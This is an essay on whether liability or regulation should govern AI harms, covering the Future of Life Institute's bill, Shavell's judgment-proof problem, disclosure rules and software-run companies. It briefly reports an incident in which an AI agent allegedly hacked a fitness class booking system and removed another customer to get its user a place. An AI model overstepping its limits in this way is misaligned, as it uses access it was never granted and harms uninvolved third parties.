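People who want to restrict liability worry that developers would have to pay for the harm their AI systems do without receiving most of the value they create. Suppose a free AI medical assistant prevents 1,000 deaths a year, but its errors cause 120. At $10 million a life, it does $10 billion of good and $1.2 billion of harm. If the developer earns $500 million from it and is strictly liable for the 120 deaths, the developer will withdraw a product that saves far more people than it kills. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing and could keep offering it.

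The Future of Life Institute's bill is aimed at catastrophes, but it might also cover small errors that add up. It counts harm from a single event or over any twelve months. If courts added up deaths from separate errors, a widely used assistant could pass 100 in a year without anything most people would call a disaster. Lawmakers could fix this by counting only deaths that share a cause, such as one attack or one faulty update.

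The broader disagreement is about who benefits from AI. Weil thinks developers and their customers receive most of the benefits, while strangers bear most of the risk. If so, liability only makes developers pay for costs they now impose on others, and customers can share the expense through higher prices. But if Trout is right that AI may also benefit many people who never pay for it, full liability could discourage worthwhile work. Both can be right about different products. A new drug can help many people who aren't the developer's customers, but that is a better argument for subsidizing medical research than for excusing a developer from paying for the damage from a cyberattack.

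Strict rules could also push development to other countries. Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for injuries in a country with strict rules, but that collecting damages would be difficult if the developer had few assets there. Treaties could require countries' courts to enforce each other's judgments.

### Why regulation might have to lead

Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, had already compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article. Liability works better when companies know more than the government about the dangers and the cost of avoiding them, because each can choose its own precautions. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. These conditions favour liability for ordinary software failures but regulation for extinction risks, since no company could pay for the harm and no one would survive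 to sue.

A regulator can require tests before a release and stop a release that fails them, without needing a victim, a near miss or proof of who caused the harm. Weil thinks liability should be at the centre of AI policy, but lists problems it handles badly. Developers will do too little safety research if rivals can copy the results. People harmed by election interference are unlikely to have a claim. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages, so liability would have little effect on an AI project that a government took over.

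The main objection is that regulators may not know enough to set good rules and that AI changes faster than they can revise them. Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. If developers understand their models better than officials do, the threat of having to pay for harm could lead them to use that knowledge, while a fixed list of safety measures would not.

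But developers may not understand the models well enough either. Anthropic told investors that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. A company that cannot estimate a risk cannot weigh it against a future court award. A regulator would have the same difficulty, but it could require the company to wait until someone had better evidence.

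Regulation also needs penalties large enough to deter companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is a two-hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's cash. Liability for actual damage would be a much stronger deterrent for accidents that the company could pay for, so there is a good case for using both liability and regulation, with regulators taking the lead on the largest risks.

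Disclosure rules would help both courts and regulators. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic says little about risks to the public and that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about those risks. People considering buying Anthropic shares currently have a legal right to more information about the company's dangers than people who might be injured by them.

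### Giving AI agents their own companies

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, raise the question of limited liability in an unusual form. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The agent owned nothing and could not be sued, so any claim would have to be against the people and companies behind it.

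The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow software to run a company with no human owner. Someone would form a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company would act as the software decided, and then withdraw from the company. The company could hold money, make contracts and appear in court. People trading with it would need to check only its own assets, just as a wool supplier in Florence needed to know only the cloth trade.

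This could work well for contract creditors, who could demand a deposit or refuse to deal, but it would be dangerous for everyone else. If the company had $10,000 and the agent did $10 million of damage, victims would face the same problem as when a parent company puts a hazardous plant in a subsidiary with few assets. The user and the developer, who could have made the agent safer, might escape liability. Losing the $10,000 would not deter the software unless someone had designed it to avoid such losses.

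LoPucki warned in 2018 that companies run by software would be useful to criminals, and that states competing for incorporation fees would have little reason to refuse such companies. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims, and lawmakers could let them sue the people behind the agent's company as well as the company itself. The Future of Life Institute's bill is stricter about catastrophes. It treats no AI system as a legal person, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.
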